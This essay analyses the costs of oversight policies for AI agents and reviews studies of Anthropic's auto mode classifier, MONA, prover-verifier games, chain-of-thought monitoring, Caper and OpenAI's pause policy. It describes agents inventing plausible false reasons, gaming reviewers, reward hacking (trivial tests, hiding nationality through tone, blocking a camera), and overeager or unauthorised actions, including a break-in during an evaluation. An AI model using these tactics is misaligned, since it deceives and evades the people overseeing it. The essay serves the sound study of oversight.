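The most important omission is an agent with different goals, which might gain by hiding a hazard. Suppose the robot may care only about the number of items it moves, in which case it never reports hazards. Suppose also that a falling stack could injure someone, so the loss is 8,400 points and the threshold is about 4.9%. If the operator puts the chance that the robot has this other goal above about 12%, she should halt a grab even when the robot hasn't asked for oversight. Neither Tong's model nor the Oversight Game allows her to do so.

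Economists have long studied how far to trust an agent whose interests differ from one's own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic delegation models assume the person delegating knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. It proposes treating both the agent's alignment and its capability as uncertain when deciding whether to delegate.

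In Tong's model, the robot also can't choose a different grab. It gives no reason for its request, so the operator doesn't have to judge whether an explanation is true. A real agent can usually choose what to propose and what to say about it, and a policy of halting unexplained actions may affect both choices.

### How the policy changes what the agent does

Limiting an agent's permissions can make it harder for the agent to bypass engineers, but the agent will still decide what to propose, how to explain its proposals and when to ask for review.

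An agent may choose a worse action because it is easier to justify. Suppose the server agent can make a change that saves 10 hours but has a 60% chance of looking pointless, or a more familiar change that saves 5 hours and that the engineers will certainly understand. If the engineers halt whatever looks pointless, the first change saves only 4 hours on average, so the agent should propose the second. The company then saves 5 hours less than it could have, but the engineers never halt anything. Judging by their records, the engineers would think the policy wasted no time, and if the agent did this often, they might conclude that they now understood it better.

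This happens only if the agent has a choice of actions, can partly predict what the engineers will understand, and has a reason to avoid a halt. It can happen even if the agent and the engineers have the same goals. But the effect disappears if a halt wastes little time and the agent can try again. If the agent proposes the better change first and falls back on the familiar one after a halt, it saves an average of 7 hours, minus 60% of the time lost to a halt. This is better than proposing the familiar change first as long as a halt wastes less than about 3 hours and 20 minutes. The engineers could also ask the agent to list the options it rejected because it expected the engineers to object, although an agent with different goals might leave some out.

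The policy may also reward plausible but false reasons. Suppose the engineers will halt a change unless the agent invents a reason for it. If they believe the reason, the agent gains 4 hours of completed work. If they discover that it is false, they suspend the agent, and it loses 36 hours of work. The agent does better by lying when the chance of discovery is below 4/(4 + 36), or 10%. A wide capability gap makes discovery less likely, so the agent has the strongest incentive to lie when the engineers depend most on what it tells them.

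This requires that the agent can invent convincing reasons and that engineers can't reliably check them. An agent whose goals differ from the company's has an obvious motive to lie. An agent that shares the company's goals may have a motive too, if it is sure a change is good but its real reason is too complicated to explain. An agent can also give false reasons without planning to deceive anyone. If developers train it to get its changes approved, training will favour explanations that engineers accept, whether or not they are true. Garber and colleagues cite research by Lang and others showing that an AI system may learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws when the people rating it can't see everything.

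Finally, an agent may ask for review too often. In the earlier example, a specialist's review took 2 hours and a harmful change lost 100, so the agent should ask when the chance of harm is above 2%. But if a review takes only 6 minutes of the agent's own time, while the engineers hold it responsible for the full 100 hours, it benefits from asking whenever the chance is above 0.1%. This happens only if the agent bears a smaller share of the time lost to reviews than of the time lost to harm. It doesn't happen in Tong's model, because both players bear the full loss from every request. An agent with different goals might also ask too often to bury one harmful change among hundreds of harmless ones, hoping that the reviewers are too tired to notice.

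Penalizing the agent for each review it requests would discourage unnecessary requests, but too large a penalty could discourage necessary ones too. The penalty also wouldn't keep reviewers from wrongly stopping good changes, which gives the agent another reason not to ask. The engineers would need to track how often the agent asks for review and how often its requests are justified.

Random checks could discourage agents from giving false reasons. Suppose the engineers investigate one in five of the explained changes, and an investigation exposes a false reason 60% of the time. A false reason then has a 12% chance of being discovered, which is just enough to make lying not worthwhile for the agent in the example. If each investigation takes 2 hours, checking the first agent's explained changes would take about 150 hours for every 1,000 changes it proposes, or about 15% of what the company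 saves by using the agent under the halting policy. If investigations exposed a more capable agent's false reasons only 30% of the time, the engineers would have to investigate more than a third of its explained changes to deter it from lying.

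## Experiments on what reviewers catch and what restricted agents lose

The calculations and games above use invented figures for how often an overseer spots a harmful action and how much useful work a restriction prevents. Researchers have measured both, usually in separate experiments.

### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands at this step. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved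 it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier called auto mode, which reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

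Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers added little as a second check because they refused only 5.2% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

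The company was testing its own product, and it published the results when it made that product the default. The testers worked in a test environment, and a developer with years of work to lose might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured only missed harms. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, and the announcement gives none for this experiment. The human result is ambiguous for the same reason. In signal detection terms, the testers may have been unable to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or they may have become so used to safe prompts that they approved almost everything. The decline during sessions suggests that habit was at least part of the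 problem, since people are unlikely to forget within a session what a destructive command looks like. But the announcement doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draws on other people's research. They connect approval fatigue to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system automates, the less practised and informed its operator is when something goes wrong. They also cite evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it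 passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments, rotating reviewers, and teaching them to recognise fatigue.

The commands in the experiment were recognisably dangerous, whereas an unexplained action may be harmful in a way that even an attentive reviewer can't see. The same testers, working at the same pace, seem unlikely to have caught a larger share of such actions. Suppose the engineers who oversee the first server agent send its unexplained changes to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful ones and never stops a good one. Even if the review took no time, the company would lose an average of 6.3 hours per unexplained change, compared with 3.7 if the engineers halted them all. A reviewer who caught 89% would lose the company less time than halting every unexplained change, as long as they stopped fewer than about 78% of the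 good ones.

A replication would be most useful if researchers outside the company counted false alarms and included some commands whose danger people could discover only by investigating. The researchers could also ask some testers to halt any command whose purpose they couldn't see. That would directly test the policy of halting unexplained actions, and the engineers in the example would learn whether people can follow such a rule after 50 routine prompts.

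### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

If reviewers miss so much, developers might instead train agents not to take steps that reviewers can't follow. In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind test a way to do this with reinforcement learning. They want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that work together in a way its designers wouldn't want.

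Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. Suppose the server agent can take a step that loses 1 hour and makes possible a second step that earns 20. Ordinary training gives the first step a total of −1 + 20, or 19, so the agent learns to take it. Under MONA, the credit for a step is

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. If she can see that the first step prepares for the second, she might add 20, and the agent will learn the plan. If she can't see any use for it, she adds nothing, the step scores −1, and the agent learns not to take it.

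This also works if the 20 hours aren't real and the second step only tampers with the program that counts them. The overseer doesn't have to discover the tampering, because training never rewards a first step whose purpose she can't see. But for the same reason, the agent won't learn the plan if the 20 hours are real and she fails to foresee them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model had nothing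 to gain from making its later work easier, and it learned to write more varied tests. It earned less reward than the ordinarily trained model, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had withheld. The researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems to improve much, and the instruction may have affected what it learned.

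In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A second model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points.

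The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher and hardly ever triggered the penalty, because it had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't. MONA therefore lost the points above 0.4, but the model could have earned them only by using information it was supposed to ignore.

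The third environment was a small grid world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned this trick, but the MONA agent, which looked only one step ahead, didn't. This time MONA could also reduce performance on the intended task, which the agent completed less consistently when the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval. Letting it plan a few steps ahead improved its performance, but when it planned too far ahead, it began to block the camera.

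Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction in which two agents bid against each other. They expected ordinary training to make the agents collude to keep prices low. The agents experimented with collusion but didn't settle on it, so the researchers couldn't tell whether MONA would have prevented it.

### What the MONA experiments leave open

In all three main environments, the plans that the overseer's approval didn't support were bad ones. The environments are therefore a good test of whether MONA prevents cheating, but they show little about how much useful work it loses, because none contained a plan that was both puzzling and excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the move's value surprised human experts. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably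 still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They proposed it mainly for much more capable systems.

An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals how well an expert would do from there on, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can compare every available step, including some the expert wouldn't have considered. MONA would lose nothing if the approval reflected the best possible plan, but giving that approval would require already understanding the plan, and an overseer much less capable than the agent doesn't.

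The overseer could try to improve her approval by looking at results. In the loan environment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make each decision and used its score as the approval for the summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone. Waiting to see whether a puzzling deletion broke anything is still a good way to decide about that deletion. But if developers reward an agent whenever its puzzling steps appear to have worked, they also reward it for making bad steps look successful.

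Better foresight is safer than hindsight in this respect. For example, the overseer could ask a team of researchers to predict how useful a step will be, and the agent could then learn any plan that the team understood. This would recover some of the lost capability, but it would take more of people's time. The team might also approve a step because they expect it to earn a high reward, without noticing that the reward is undeserved.

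MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also benefit from misleading the overseer about how useful a step will be. Developers therefore still need reviewers who can judge single steps, and should keep the steps small enough to judge.

### The legibility tax

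MONA restricts which plans an agent learns. Developers can also let an agent look for the best answer and train it to present its work so that a less capable reviewer can check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured how this training affects accuracy, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

The researchers first trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Paid reviewers then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those it had written before training. The difference was largest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most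 useful. The main study had 75 reviewers and collected 15,983 judgements.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game. Each round has two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

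The next verifier learns from both kinds of solution, so it becomes harder to fool. Ideally, the helpful prover eventually writes only correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, however persuasive. Neither model fully reaches this ideal in practice.

By the end of training, reviewers could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, and the prover had become considerably more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

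The result depended on the capability gap between the two models. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced inaccurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work. If that is right, training an agent to present its work clearly won't help an overseer whose understanding is too far behind the agent's.

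These were easy problems with known answers, and training required those answers. A company that uses an agent to maintain its servers often won't know which changes were correct, even afterwards.

Kirchner and colleagues also thought they might have overestimated the tax, because their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs by training one model, the solver, to find correct answers, and another, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated answers were right. A single model that they trained in roughly the original way got 22.3% right.

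This suggests the tax may be largely avoidable, but the evidence is limited. Kim and Lee used small, older models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

A translated solution may not show an overseer how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer. That is enough for a maths problem, because a valid proof supports its conclusion however the solver found it. But if the server agent proposes deleting a folder, a translator might produce a convincing case for the deletion that is unrelated to the agent's reasons.

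### The price of readable reasoning

An overseer who wants to know an agent's real reasons can try reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer or act. Keeping this reasoning readable may mean using a slower or less accurate model.

Some of this readability currently seems to come without special effort. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate other models' reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same result. Several of the most advanced models of the time scored well on both measures on difficult problems. The researchers recommend using the measures to check whether design changes make a model's reasoning less readable. They warn that the ratings don't show what would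 happen if a model tried to evade monitoring.

Developers may still have to choose between readable reasoning and other improvements. For example, long reasoning takes time and computing power, so they have a reason to train models to reason more briefly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that this training mostly makes the reasoning less faithful, so it is a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. But the training largely preserves monitorability, or how useful the reasoning is for detecting unwanted behaviour. Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily give developers better oversight, because one model can write longer reasoning than another and be much harder to monitor.

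A company could lose more by giving up a more capable kind of model. Some designs might do part of their reasoning in internal calculations that never appear as words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats the effect of such designs on monitoring as an open question and suggests studying hybrids that keep some of the reasoning visible. If a less readable design saved an extra 2 hours on each of the server agent's 950 good changes in every 1,000, a company that refused to use it would lose 1,900 hours. Refusing would be worthwhile only if readable reasoning helped the company prevent at least 19 harmful changes that it would otherwise have missed, each of which would have lost it 100 hours.

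Readable reasoning can also leave out what matters most. In the loan experiment, the ordinary model's summaries were readable but almost never mentioned nationality. The penalty for mentioning it probably didn't cause the model to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for discussing nationality, and it still conveyed the information through tone. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that training for correct decisions then led it to convey the information another way. An overseer who wants informative reasoning therefore has to consider how the agent's final result is rewarded, as well as whether anyone penalises what it writes.

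### Halted actions and strategies never learned

An oversight policy can lose useful work by halting good actions while an agent is in use, or by training the agent so that it never learns some good strategies. Halting the first server agent's 570 good but unexplained changes lost 2,280 hours of work, but the engineers still had a record of them. If they later understood 100 of those changes, and these were still useful, they could approve them and recover 400 hours.

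Suppose the developer instead trained the agent to propose only changes whose value the engineers could foresee. The agent would never propose the 570 changes. If it replaced each one with a more familiar change that saved 2.5 hours, the company would lose 855 hours compared with the originals. If it found no replacements, the company would lose the full 2,280. In both cases, the engineers' records wouldn't show the loss. The engineers could relax a halting policy in an afternoon, but the developer would have to retrain the agent to teach it strategies it had never learned.

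An important advantage of restricting training is that it doesn't rely on someone noticing the danger in time. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, it may be worth giving up many good strategies to have an agent that rarely attempts a harmful one, especially when the harm would be irreversible.

To measure what restricted training loses, a developer has to train a second agent without the restriction and compare the two. Kirchner and colleagues could do this because they knew the correct answers to the maths problems. Without a reliable measure of performance, the comparison can mislead developers. In MONA's programming environment, the ordinary model earned more reward but wrote worse programs. A developer who looked only at the reward would have concluded that MONA made the model less capable.

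## Records from deployed systems that block or pause AI actions

AI companies already stop agents in everyday work without first finding out why the agents acted. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions that the user hasn't authorised. OpenAI expects its staff to pause a flagged training run unless they can show that the flag is a mistake. Both companies have published some figures on these policies, and outside researchers have tested auto mode.

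### Blocking what the user didn't authorise

Auto mode is the automated reviewer that caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default on several Claude Code plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem auto mode was meant to solve. Users were approving 93% of permission prompts, and the company's incident log included cases of agents doing more than anyone wanted. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls such agents *overeager* because they try to help but take initiative in ways the user didn't intend.

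Auto mode lets an agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because people can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or sending data to a website, go to a classifier, a language model that permits or blocks them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its earlier actions. It decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster and tries to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block the deletion, since the job might belong to someone else. The agent may have had a good reason for picking that job, but the classifier doesn't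 have to judge whether it did.

This is the same approach as checking an approval log before a deletion. It doesn't penalise an agent just for being hard to understand, because a puzzling action can go ahead if it falls within what the user asked for. But it will block some excellent ideas that the user would have welcomed but never thought to request.

Withholding the agent's reasoning prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic also tested a version in which the classifier additionally received the agent's messages and the results of its actions, and it did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the proposed actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design still withholds some useful information from the classifier, which can't determine whether the agent looked up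 or made up the name of a job that the user never named.

### When the blocking is worthwhile

The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged, and can overrule it. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and missed harms on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

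| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common dangerous actions are. If, for example, 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the two stages together would block about 8.3 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. This is better than blocking nothing if allowing a dangerous action is more than about 5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (40 ÷ 8.3).

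The first stage alone would block about one more dangerous action and 809 more harmless ones than both stages together. It is therefore better only if missing one dangerous action is worse than blocking about 780 harmless ones. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, both break-even figures would be about ten times as high.

The lower break-even figure is fairly insensitive to errors in the miss rate. The 17% miss rate represents only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but the break-even figure would still be between about 4 and 6. The higher figure is much less certain because it depends on a difference of about five actions between the two designs. If the true difference in their miss rates were half as large, the figure would be nearly 1,600.

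The 52 actions also include only those that somebody recognised as a problem, so a harmful action that looked sensible to everyone wouldn't be in the sample. The miss rate for such actions could be much higher, and they are the ones that should most worry an overseer who is far less capable than the agent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A rule based on authorisation therefore still requires a judgment about what the user meant, even though it doesn't require one about what the agent was thinking.

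### Cheaper false alarms

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore requires a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another route.

The best choice depends heavily on how much time a false alarm loses. Suppose a missed harm loses 100 hours, as with the server agent. If a false alarm loses 4 hours of useful work, a missed harm is 25 times as bad, and using both stages together is the best choice. If the agent can get the same result another way in five minutes, a missed harm is 1,200 times as bad, and the first stage alone looks better. So an overseer who can reduce the time lost to each false alarm should be willing to block more actions.

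A retry does little harm only if the second route is nearly as good as the first. If a referee had vetoed move 37, AlphaGo could have played elsewhere within seconds, but it would have lost whatever made move 37 better. Likewise, if a false alarm blocks an agent's best plan because it is unusual, the agent loses the difference in value between that plan and the second one, and people may not notice the loss if the second plan works.

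Retries also give an agent more chances to do harm. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts at a harmful result, an agent that made three independent attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Auto mode limits this risk by escalating to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

But this limit makes frequent false alarms a bigger problem. With the first stage alone, an agent would use up its twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The user would soon have to answer prompts again, and people approve those almost automatically. The figure of 780 therefore overstates the case for using only the first stage.

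### Results from ordinary use

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

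This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag both kinds of session equally often. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, such harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

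At companies on the Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Faster developers may have been more likely to choose auto mode, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. The figure also doesn't show how much work the blocking prevented. To measure that, Anthropic would need to compare auto mode with an agent that runs uninterrupted.

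The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing people down. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of a block. It is hard to tell whether the 10% is a good result without knowing how many of the blocks were justified.

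### Harder tests by outside researchers

Other researchers chose harder cases and got much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't. For example, a user might ask the agent to clear out old computing jobs when some similarly named jobs belonged to a colleague. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. A language model then judged each action against that list, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases.

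The agent made or attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something it wasn't authorised to touch. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81%). Some of the 115 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. But the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised changes it did check.

Auto mode blocked 49 actions, of which 27 (55%) were unauthorised, and permitted 204, of which 115 (56%) were unauthorised. So in this test, a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. When the researchers made the same tasks riskier, for instance by moving them from a test system to a live one, auto mode blocked more actions but got no better at telling unauthorised ones from authorised ones. It blocked 25% of unauthorised actions instead of 12%, and 35% of authorised ones instead of 9%.

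Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side. The tasks were artificial, and the results are for the April 2026 version of auto mode. Agents also sometimes repeated a blocked command in smaller pieces, which inflated the number of false alarms. Still, unclear instructions are common in real work, and the test shows that a policy based on authorisation can fail when nobody has said exactly what the agent may do.

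Auto mode still didn't reduce the amount of work the agent completed safely. The agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks without touching anything forbidden, compared with 38 when the researchers switched the checks off. They ran each task only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later test, did find that auto mode reduced the number of tasks completed safely. It used 682 programming tasks in which an obvious way of doing the job would cause harm. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm and the agent completed 57.4% safely. With auto mode, those figures fell to 14.8% and 44.0%. Auto mode therefore lost about 2.7 safely completed tasks for every harmful result it prevented. On these figures, it was worth using if a harmful result was more than 2.7 times as bad as an unfinished task.

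That ratio may make auto mode look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so they tested Anthropic's design but not the product people use. The run without approval also seems to have used a different agent program, which may account for some of the unfinished tasks.

### Checking what an action does

Wu and colleagues were mainly testing their own system, Caper, which judges an agent's commands by their effects rather than by the agent's hidden reasons. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records the effects, such as which files changed or whether the command tried to contact another computer. A language model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request. If they do, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

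This automates the practice of trying a change on a copy of the servers, and the results suggest that the idea works. With Caper, 6.7% of the same 682 tasks ended in harm and the agent completed 48.6% safely, both better than with auto mode.

The researchers also built 102 pairs of tasks to find out why. In each pair, the user's request and the command to carry it out were the same, but in one version the project's own software also destroyed a file that the user needed. A reviewer who read only the request and the command could not tell the two versions apart. Caper blocked the command in 86 of the 102 dangerous tasks and in only 1 of the 102 safe ones. The same language model blocked 63 of the safe ones when it had no record of the effects.

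Asking a model to predict an action's effects reduced harm about as much as observing them did, but the reviewer still blocked 63 of the safe tasks, apparently because the predictions left room for doubt. This is good evidence that, when an overseer can't follow an agent's plan, observing an action's results in a safe place is a better use of effort than thinking harder about what the agent might be trying to do.

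Caper is also fairly fast. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and isolating each permitted command added about half a second. But Caper can undo only what happens inside its copy, so it needs to cut off the network while a command runs. It wouldn't reveal harm that appears weeks later or only in combination with other actions. Wu and colleagues designed the paired tasks themselves, and none of the tasks involved an agent trying to deceive the system.

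### Pausing when nobody can rule out a problem

OpenAI's policy applies mainly to models that it is still training and testing. The company announced the policy in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. Early tests had also suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

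Under the new policy, automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works. They pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can *conclusively* determine within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

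Unlike auto mode, this system uses the model's reasoning as evidence. But staff can pause a run without first finding that the model had a bad reason. If time runs out and they still don't know what the model was doing, they should stop the run.

The word "conclusively" implies a low threshold for intervening. If the staff require 99% confidence that a flag is false, they will pause a run whenever the chance of a real violation is above 1%. This policy is right if missing a violation is at least 99 times as bad as a needless pause, which seems plausible for the most serious alerts. Engineers can usually resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but nobody can undo the theft of another company's data.

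The activity can continue while the staff investigate, so up to an hour might pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. This is soon enough to stop a harmful project that takes days, but not an irreversible action that takes seconds. OpenAI limits the damage in the meantime with other measures, such as running models in isolated environments with restricted internet access. Auto mode, by contrast, makes its decision before each action.

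The rule will also cause more needless pauses as models become harder to understand. Suppose staff can now clear 80% of false alarms in time. If they could clear only 40% for a more capable model, needless pauses would triple, even if the model behaved no worse. There is already some reason to expect such a drop. Fortune (2026) reports that part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language, which makes it much harder for people to monitor what the model is doing and why. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that even written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives.

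### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. With a fixed amount of computing power for a job, the company can therefore do about a sixth less of that job (1 − 1/1.2). The monitoring uses this computing power even if it never finds anything, whereas investigations use resources only after a flag.

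A sixth is much less than the 60% of useful work the engineers lost by halting the server agent's unexplained changes. But that figure leaves out the work lost to pauses, and it applies only to the activity that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing power this activity accounted for, so the 20% can't be converted into a figure for the whole company. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

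The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These delays came from improving security after the break-in, so they shouldn't be attributed to the 30-minute rule. To judge that rule, an overseer would need to know how many flags the staff clear in time and how many pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

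### Starting cautiously and adjusting

OpenAI paused one of its models earlier in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. While a limited number of employees were using it, the model took actions that they didn't want and earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor. By July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI hadn't observed any serious breach of its safeguards.

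The monitor reviews all of the model's work, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. When it finds a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore does little harm, as with auto mode's retries. But the safeguard depends on the user looking closely before resuming. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight of their agents.

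OpenAI says the first version of its safeguards was "deliberately conservative", and that it has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. Starting strict and relaxing later is sensible because at first nobody knows how often the new monitor will be wrong, and the model may behave in untested ways. Each false alarm then provides evidence about which actions are harmless, and the company can relax the rules accordingly.

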